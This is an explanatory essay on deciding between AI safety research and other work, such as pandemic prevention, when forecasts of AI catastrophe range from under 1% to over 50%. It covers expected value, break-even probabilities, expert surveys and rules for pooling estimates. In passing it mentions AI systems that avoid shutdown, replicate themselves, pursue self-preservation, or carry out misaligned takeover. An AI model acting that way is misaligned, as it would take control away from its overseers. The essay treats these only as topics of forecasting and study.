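# Choosing research careers when estimates of AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude

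## The decision a researcher or funder faces

AI catastrophe means harm from advanced artificial intelligence on the scale of a civilisation. Some writers use the term for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, some only for human extinction, and some also for people permanently losing control of their own affairs. Informed people put the chance of such an outcome this century anywhere from far below 1% to above 50%. AI safety research is a growing field that tries to make it less likely. Scientists have to decide whether to join the field, and philanthropists whether to fund it, while informed people still disagree about the risk.

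### Who chooses, and among what

A scientist who has just finished a doctorate and wants to do as much good as possible could go into AI safety research, which studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and how to notice when they do not. In *AI safety technical research*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours considers the work moderately tractable and says it is highly uncertain about its whole assessment. It still concludes that, for someone with the right fit, this may be the highest-impact career there is.

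The scientist could also work on a different problem, such as preventing pandemics. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* describes the case for this work as much less speculative than the case for AI safety. Pandemics have already killed tens of millions, people have deliberately produced pathogens, and experts broadly agree on several useful measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment. The nonprofit still ranks the problem below AI safety, mainly because it thinks a pandemic is less likely to end humanity's future outright. It recommends pandemic work to people who do not expect AI to be very dangerous.

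Estimates of pandemic risk are also uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, some researchers put the chance of a biological catastrophe causing human extinction within the next 100 years above 1 in 10,000, and potentially as high as 1 in 100. But much of the value of pandemic work does not depend on preventing extinction, since faster detection and better masks would also help against another COVID-19.

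The scientist could instead earn to give, which 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines as taking a job that pays more than one would otherwise have earned and donating much of the extra to people who work on pressing problems. This path makes most sense for someone better suited to the high-paying job than to the direct work. Someone who chooses it still has to decide which problem to fund.

Large funders face that question with bigger sums. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), whose author used to work for Coefficient, the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Coefficient also funds biosecurity and global health, so the money it gives to AI safety could have gone to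 those causes instead.

A funder can divide its money among several problems, while a scientist can do roughly one job at a time. In global health and wellbeing, Coefficient aims for grants that do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that multiplier to AI safety, where grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, according to 80,000 Hours. Some view of how likely catastrophe is presumably influences the size of the overall budget, but grantmakers may never put a number on that likelihood when deciding on an individual grant.

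### Credence, expected value and the margin

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in AI catastrophe thinks it has a 10% chance of happening. Two people can hold different credences without either miscalculating, because they may have seen different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently.

The standard way to get from credences to a choice is expected value: the average of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with someone who wonders whether to spend a year living on a boat. If the boat turns out to be seaworthy, the year is worth 200 units to the sailor; if it does not, 20. Staying at home is worth 100 either way. With a 50% chance of a seaworthy boat, the expected value of sailing is

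0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110,

so the sailor should go. In general, for an action A and possible states of the world s,

EV(A) = Σ p(s) × v(A, s),

where p(s) is the probability of a state and v(A, s) is how good the result of A would be in that state. Thoma writes of utility, a measure of how much the person deciding wants an outcome. For someone who wants to do good, v measures the good done. A modest change in p can reverse the verdict. At a 40% chance of a seaworthy boat, sailing is worth only 92, and the sailor should stay at home.

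The variable v should measure marginal value, the good that one more researcher or one more dollar adds, given the people and money already committed. This is easily confused with average value. Suppose that 1,000 researchers together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, an average of a thousandth of a point each. The next recruit will usually add less, because the existing researchers have taken the most promising projects and the employer might otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good. A funder that wants the most expected good should likewise compare what the last dollar achieves in each area, and move money to where it achieves more until the difference disappears.

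Extra money and extra people can differ greatly in value within the same field. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. If that is right, an extra dollar given to Coefficient does little in the short run, while an extra person able to judge grants does a lot. Muehlhauser was explaining why people should apply for such jobs, so his estimate may be too high, but other major funders also told 80,000 Hours that they were short of staff.

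### A new PhD and four advisers

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a new PhD can do either pandemic research worth 1 unit of good or AI safety research worth 20 × p units, where p is the probability of AI catastrophe. One way to read the formula is that safety research is worth 20 units if the world is on course for an AI catastrophe and nothing otherwise, while pandemic research is worth 1 unit either way. The 20 combines judgements about how much is at stake and how much one researcher can change.

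The PhD asks four advisers for p. They answer 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and the PhD finds all four equally credible.

| Adviser's credence in AI catastrophe | Value of safety research (20 × p) | Difference from pandemic research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 units | −0.98 |
| 1% | 0.2 units | −0.8 |
| 10% | 2 units | +1 |
| 50% | 10 units | +9 |

The two jobs are equally good when 20 × p = 1, so the break-even point is p = 5%. Two advisers give estimates below that and two give estimates above it. A PhD who chooses safety research when p is really 0.1% gives up a little under 1 unit, but one who chooses pandemic research when p is really 50% gives up 9.

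Doctors have worked with break-even probabilities of this kind for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the answer as

P_t = 1 / (1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. The PhD's problem has the same form. If catastrophe is on its way, safety research does 20 − 1 = 19 units more good than pandemic research, so B is 19. If it is not, the PhD has forgone 1 unit, so H is 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

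### When a 500-fold disagreement matters

The highest of the four credences is 500 times the lowest. Because the value of safety research is calculated by multiplying the probability of catastrophe by other inputs, one adviser's figure makes the job worth 500 times as much as another's. Few other inputs vary so widely. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a post by a first-year university student who was weighing safety research against entrepreneurship and donations, estimates that the best charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, a range of less than a factor of two. Its multipliers for an early-career researcher's output, compared with the average researcher's, run from 0.3 to 0.8. The student judged that the probability of catastrophe was the input with the widest disagreement and the one that mattered most.

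The post also shows, unintentionally, that such a disagreement need not change a career decision. The student set p at 0.75%, attributed that figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and calculated that a career in safety research did as much good as donating about $5 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save lives. A member of Samotsvety then pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was actually 25%, 33 times higher. The student now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply, so its dollar figures deserve little weight. But the error did not reverse the student's choice, because hardly any graduate can give away $5 million a year and a higher p only strengthens the case for research. Even at 0.38%, the lowest estimate the student considered, the equivalent donation was about $2.5 million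 a year.

A choice between two jobs therefore depends on which side of the break-even point the estimates fall. If the PhD's pandemic research were worth 0.01 units instead of 1, break-even would be 0.05% and all four advisers' estimates would favour safety research. If it were worth 15 units, break-even would be 75% and none of them would. In either case, the advisers' 500-fold disagreement would not affect the PhD's choice.

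The probability can also cancel out. Several readers of the post objected that the student should have compared safety research with donations to safety research, because GiveWell's charities were never the best alternative for someone worried about AI. In that comparison, p multiplies the value of both options. If a high earner's donations would pay for two additional researchers as good as the earner would have been, donating does twice as much good as doing the research, whether p is 0.1% or 50%. The same is true for a funder choosing between two safety projects aimed at the same danger. The disagreement about p matters again if the funder is also considering a pandemic project.

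Sometimes another input is nearly as uncertain. The student could find no measurement of how much safety research reduces the danger, and thought the combined work of about 1,100 people might lower the risk by anywhere from 0.03 to 3 percentage points. Knowing p exactly would not narrow that hundredfold range. One commenter argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. If that were true of the PhD's work, the 20 in the formula would be negative, and a higher p would be a reason to avoid the work.

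Changing p while holding the 20 fixed assumes that the two are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic medical threshold works only if the probability of disease is independent of the value of the outcomes. When doctors define a disease by the events that treatment is meant to prevent, those events are counted twice and the threshold is wrong. With AI, independence may fail for a different reason. An adviser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may do so because the technical problem looks very hard, and may therefore expect one more researcher to achieve little. If that adviser thinks safety research is only a tenth as effective as the PhD assumed, it is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit, the same as pandemic research. The PhD should therefore ask each adviser to estimate both the chance of catastrophe and how much one more safety researcher would achieve.

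### Risk and ambiguity

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody could supply a value for p. That may not be possible, and economists have argued about such cases since Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, introduces the problem with two urns of black and white balls. You have counted the balls in the first urn and know that exactly half are black. You know only that the second urn contains no other colours. Many people would say the chance of drawing black is 50% for both urns. But when asked to bet, people tend to prefer the urn they have counted, whether the winning colour is black or white. Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to this pattern in 1961.

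No single set of probabilities can explain preferring the counted urn for both bets. If someone wants only the better chance of winning, preferring the counted urn for a bet on black implies that they think black has less than a 50% chance in the uncounted urn. Preferring the counted urn for a bet on white implies that they think white has less than a 50% chance there too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. On the Bayesian view, a rational person assigns one probability to each claim and maximises expected value (or utility), so these bettors are making a mistake. Others reply that the bettors are responding sensibly to how little they know about the uncounted urn.

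The counted urn is a case of risk because the probabilities are known. The other is a case of ambiguity, where one can defend a range or set of probabilities but no single one. Fields differ in how they use the word "uncertainty". Hill, following economists, uses it for any case where nobody has supplied the probabilities, while Thoma mentions a convention that reserves it for cases where a person can still judge the probabilities subjectively.

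AI catastrophe looks much more like the urn whose contents no one has counted. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical model for extrapolating to large ones. Forecasters of human extinction through AI have no comparable past cases and no such model, so they must rely on personal judgement. In one large forecasting tournament, their estimates differed by a factor of at least 100.

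The essay's argument is about government policy, where officials owe the public an explanation for the burdens they impose, and it allows that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation and a PhD choosing a job are both private decision makers, so they don't have to justify their estimate of p to everyone else, but that doesn't make the estimate more reliable. The PhD also can't avoid relying on an estimate by declining to name one, because someone who accepts the payoffs, reasons by expected value and takes the pandemic job is acting as if p were no higher than 5%.

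A Bayesian would tell the PhD to settle on a single credence, however thin the evidence, and compare it with the break-even point of 5%. Someone who takes ambiguity seriously would keep the whole range from 0.1% to 50%. Because that range includes the break-even point, they couldn't rank one job above the other by expected value alone.

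## How far apart the estimates of AI catastrophe are

The answers from the four advisers in the example ranged from 0.1% to 50%. Those answers were invented, but real forecasters disagree at least as widely. Since 2022, several surveys have asked AI scientists, experienced forecasters, leaders in AI safety and the general public how likely an AI catastrophe is. The typical answer ranges from well under 1% in some groups to 25% or more in others, and members of the same group often differ by more than that.

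### The 2026 surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts on AI. This wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead, and members of the public. One question was how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

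The experts gave one set of estimates for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

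For the new PhD in the earlier example, pandemic research and safety research break even at a 5% chance of AI catastrophe. By the forecasts for 2100, the PhD should choose pandemic research if AI progress is slow and safety research if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who shared both forecasts would reach 5% by giving rapid progress a 37.5% chance. The panel doesn't provide a reliable figure for that chance. *Introducing LEAP* puts the average expert's probability at 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, but a reader who checked the full report argued that this summary misrepresents the experts' answers.

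The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe. On that view, part of the danger that a pandemic researcher works on is also AI risk. LEAP's ninth wave has the panel's latest forecasts of catastrophe, since the tenth, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about the benefits of AI.

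People who lead work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in reducing threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest was 5% and the highest 95%, so no answer was below the PhD's break-even point.

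However, the question did not mention AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war and similar dangers. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely but might not make the future bad.

In the survey, attendees also rated where the community should direct more or less of its resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most favoured more work on people using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78. Work on misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against their developers' intentions, averaged −0.14. Views on misaligned AI takeover differed by when attendees expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this work, and those who expected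 it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

When the attendees could name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research. It ranked tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy came top. Evidently, someone can think catastrophe is likely without thinking that the next researcher should do technical safety work.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos promoting work on human takeover, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on these risks. An organiser agreed that the group was selected but said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. The critic also suspected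 that some attendees had divided a fixed budget while others had voted to expand everything, which would make the −0.14 hard to interpret. A more basic problem is that someone who considers the risk negligible is unlikely to become a leader in reducing it, so the 25% is weak evidence about the risk, even though it is good evidence of what the field's leaders believe.

### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey

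Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. They forecast alone and then in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Hadshar and the institute report that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as in LEAP, at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction caused by AI, defined as a human population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

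The superforecasters put the chance of a pandemic killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 1.8%, nearly as high as their figure for AI. But they considered extinction through AI about 30 times as likely as extinction through a pandemic, which they put at 0.012%. Someone who accepts these forecasts could therefore see little difference between the two problems if they care mainly about preventing mass death, but would see a large one if they care mainly about extinction. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide 100 new researchers among the various risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

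The medians show little of how much individuals disagreed. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest. Most of that range lies far below 5%, where differences don't affect the PhD's choice. The 29 AI experts' estimates covered a smaller range, but it matters more for the decision. Apart from two outliers, their answers were spread roughly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

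*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The format may partly explain this. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants described hastily written notes, slow feedback and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

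In October 2023, a much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About half estimated the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median equals the PhD's break-even point, so the PhD would be indifferent between the two jobs if they accepted the typical AI researcher's estimate. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that this greatly distorted the results.

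Language models' estimates of AI catastrophe vary much less than experts' estimates. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts. If so, they add little to those surveys and obscure how much experts disagree.

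| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress | Same | 10% |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, no deadline | 5% |
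| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | Same | 12% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | Same | 3% |

### Why the answers differ

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. The LEAP experts who gave AI a 1% to 5% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 also gave it a 62% chance of causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by then. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. According to a press release, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, an outcome could count as catastrophic if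 it caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy, so the panel's estimates aren't directly comparable to LEAP's figures for 2030, which sound far less alarming.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, including 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and, from two pioneers of neural networks, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Public figures often don't say which outcome they mean or by when. Some people on such lists mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment, so someone who says 46% and someone who says 20% may not disagree. Yampolskiy probably disagrees with Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, who considers the probability effectively zero.

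How a question is asked can affect the answer more than what it asks about. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample reference odds, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for a "1-in-X" answer. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The follow-up both changed the answer format and added reference odds, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

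An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less suggestible, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still matter to the PhD, because a tenfold drop would take the AI researchers' median from 5% to 0.5%.

Grace and colleagues found that wording affected AI researchers' forecasts of when AI would outperform humans at every task. Participants who gave the probability of this happening by certain years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave the year by which it would reach certain probabilities put it 17 years away. Wording seemed to have smaller effects on forecasts of catastrophe. When asked about AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% when the question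 was about humans' inability to control AI causing the same result. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Estimates also differ greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using a version of the AI researchers' question. The audience's median was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress. Selection probably affected the 2022 tournament too. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good,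 and it has long promoted work on AI risk.

It is hard to tell whether people who know more about AI safety are more worried because of what they know or because worried people choose to study it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 63% of whom knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Experts less familiar with safety concepts were less worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

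Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, advisers who know the literature deserve more weight. But people may read the literature because they are already worried. Field also had each participant read one of four texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed participants' views. Longer study might still change them, but this result doesn't support the idea that a little exposure would close the gap. The correlations were also modest, only about 10% of those contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

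### Sceptics and worried forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive discussion in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 experts who were worried about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to these small changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released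 GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like replicate itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

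The institute gives a worked example of how informative the better cruxes were. A worried forecaster starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic starts at 1% and also gives some event a 20% chance. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and drop to 0.41% if it did not. Whatever happened, the worried forecaster would stay above the PhD's 5% break-even point and the sceptic below it, so if they were advising the PhD, waiting for the answers wouldn't change the advice of either.

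The two groups' headline figures differed widely, but some of their longer-term forecasts were close. The median participant in each group was about 90% confident that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. A sceptic might therefore accept that the danger is real and still advise the PhD to work on pandemics now and leave AI to later generations.

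The groups also had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species, including humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see AI systems demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

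Even so, some sceptics did not regard the risk as small. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The sceptics' median was 1% when the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, instead of extinction or permanent collapse. The worried group's answer to that question was 32%. The sceptics' figure was about eight times their figure for extinction or permanent collapse, but the two groups were still far apart.

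### Whether track records can settle the matter

If either side had predicted recent events much better, the PhD could give that side's forecasts more weight. By September 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while experts gave 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

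The four tests are weak evidence that the experts are also right about catastrophe. All four measure much the same thing, how fast AI improved over three years, and most of the disagreement about risk concerns what happens after AI becomes very capable. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%, compared with 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. Agreeing that AGI was coming would therefore have narrowed the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' only from about nine to six.

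Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple forecast of no change. The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy so far correlated with their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Further evidence for the sceptics is that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates. The tournament rewarded this skill because forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored yet. Among the AI experts, the best fifth at this task gave a median estimate of 0.24% for human extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for all the experts. Among the superforecasters, the figures were 0.088% and 0.38%. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one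 another, perhaps because they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

A commenter on the institute's announcement drew the opposite conclusion from a different contest, a 2023 forecasting competition. Some of its strongest performers, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting platform Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was small and that someone already worried about AI was more likely to notice it.

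The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about AI risk for decades, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, it will count much more against the superforecasters than against the experts, but it won't show which group is right about what AGI will do next. The PhD will probably have to choose a job before 2030 anyway.

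## Combining conflicting estimates into one probability

The PhD can't use track records to decide which of the four advisers to trust. A PhD who doesn't want to keep the whole range of answers has to combine them into a single probability, a step statisticians call pooling. The standard pooling rules give similar results when everyone's answer is between about 10% and 90%, but their results can differ several-fold when some answers are very small, as many estimates of AI catastrophe are.

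### Three pooling rules

The median is the middle answer once the answers are in order. With an even number of answers, it is by convention the average of the middle two. The PhD's advisers answered 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, so their median is 5.5%.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the n probabilities divided by n:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

For the four advisers this is 61.1% / 4, or about 15.3%.

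The geometric mean of odds uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, o = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = O / (1 + O).

The advisers' odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The fourth root of their product is about 0.0326, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so many writers call this rule log-odds averaging.

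| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Value of safety research (20 × p) | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.3% | 3.1 units | Safety research |
| Median | 5.5% | 1.1 units | Safety research, narrowly |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 0.63 units | Pandemic research |

Pandemic research is worth 1 unit, so the pooling rule alone can reverse the PhD's choice. The median leads to choosing safety research only because, with an even number of answers, it is conventionally the average of the middle two. If the PhD took the geometric mean of those two answers' odds instead, the median would also be about 3.2%.

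The tournament forecasts show the same effect. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* converts participants' forecasts of extinction through AI by 2100 into annual risks. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the annual risk is 0.120% by the arithmetic mean, 0.0129% by the median and 0.0055% by the geometric mean. Using odds instead of probabilities makes no real difference for numbers this small. If they stayed constant from 2023 to 2100, these annual risks would amount to total risks of about 8.9%, 1.0% and 0.4%. Only the 8.9% figure is above the PhD's 5% break-even point, and it overstates the average of the original forecasts because converting to annual rates before averaging gives the most worried participants extra weight.

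The choice of forecaster still matters much more than the choice of averaging rule. The largest of the three averages is 22 times the smallest, while the forecast at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the one at the 5th.

### When each rule is right

The right rule depends on why the advisers disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when various rules give exactly the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when one of several possibilities holds and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the chance of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the overall chance is 55%. The PhD would be in this position if only one of the four advisers understood AI risk, the others had nothing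 to add, and each was equally likely to be the one who understood.

When the advisers have independent evidence, neither mean is correct. Suppose two people both start at 50%, look at different evidence and arrive at 80%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by four, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but either mean would give 80%. The geometric mean of odds would be correct if both people had exaggerated, giving log odds twice as large as their evidence justified.

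Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two estimates, both means and multiplying the odds always give results on the same side of 50%. If the break-even point between two options is 50%, all three rules therefore lead to the same choice. At the PhD's break-even point of 5%, they can lead to different choices.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, examine a case that seems to favour the geometric mean. Two people with the same prior beliefs are estimating a coin's bias. One has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other has seen 30 heads in a different 100. Pooling their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically gives the result that 50 heads in 100 tosses would have justified. This is centred in the right place, but it reflects only half the evidence from their 200 tosses. The arithmetic mean does worse because it leaves two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and makes a fair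 coin look unlikely.

But each adviser gave the PhD only one probability, not probabilities for several hypotheses. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that when two people's probabilities for a coin's possible biases are pooled geometrically, the resulting chance of heads on the next toss is often exactly the arithmetic mean of their predictions. So their result gives the PhD no reason to take the geometric mean of the four advisers' odds.

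*Average probabilities, not log odds* offers a more direct argument for the arithmetic mean. In its example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. Each of three experts gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The arithmetic mean gives every event a probability of one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. A commenter suggested scaling the numbers up to total 100%, but the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

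Supporters of the geometric mean object that how low a low estimate is barely affects the arithmetic mean. If the PhD's most sceptical adviser said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 15.3%, but the geometric mean would fall from 3.2% to 0.1%. A careful forecaster presumably needs strong evidence to say one in a billion, yet that evidence barely changes the arithmetic mean.

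A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying. The reply was that the tenth person may know something the others don't. If the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year, nine people might see a long sequence and say 1 in 100 million, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can get both right.

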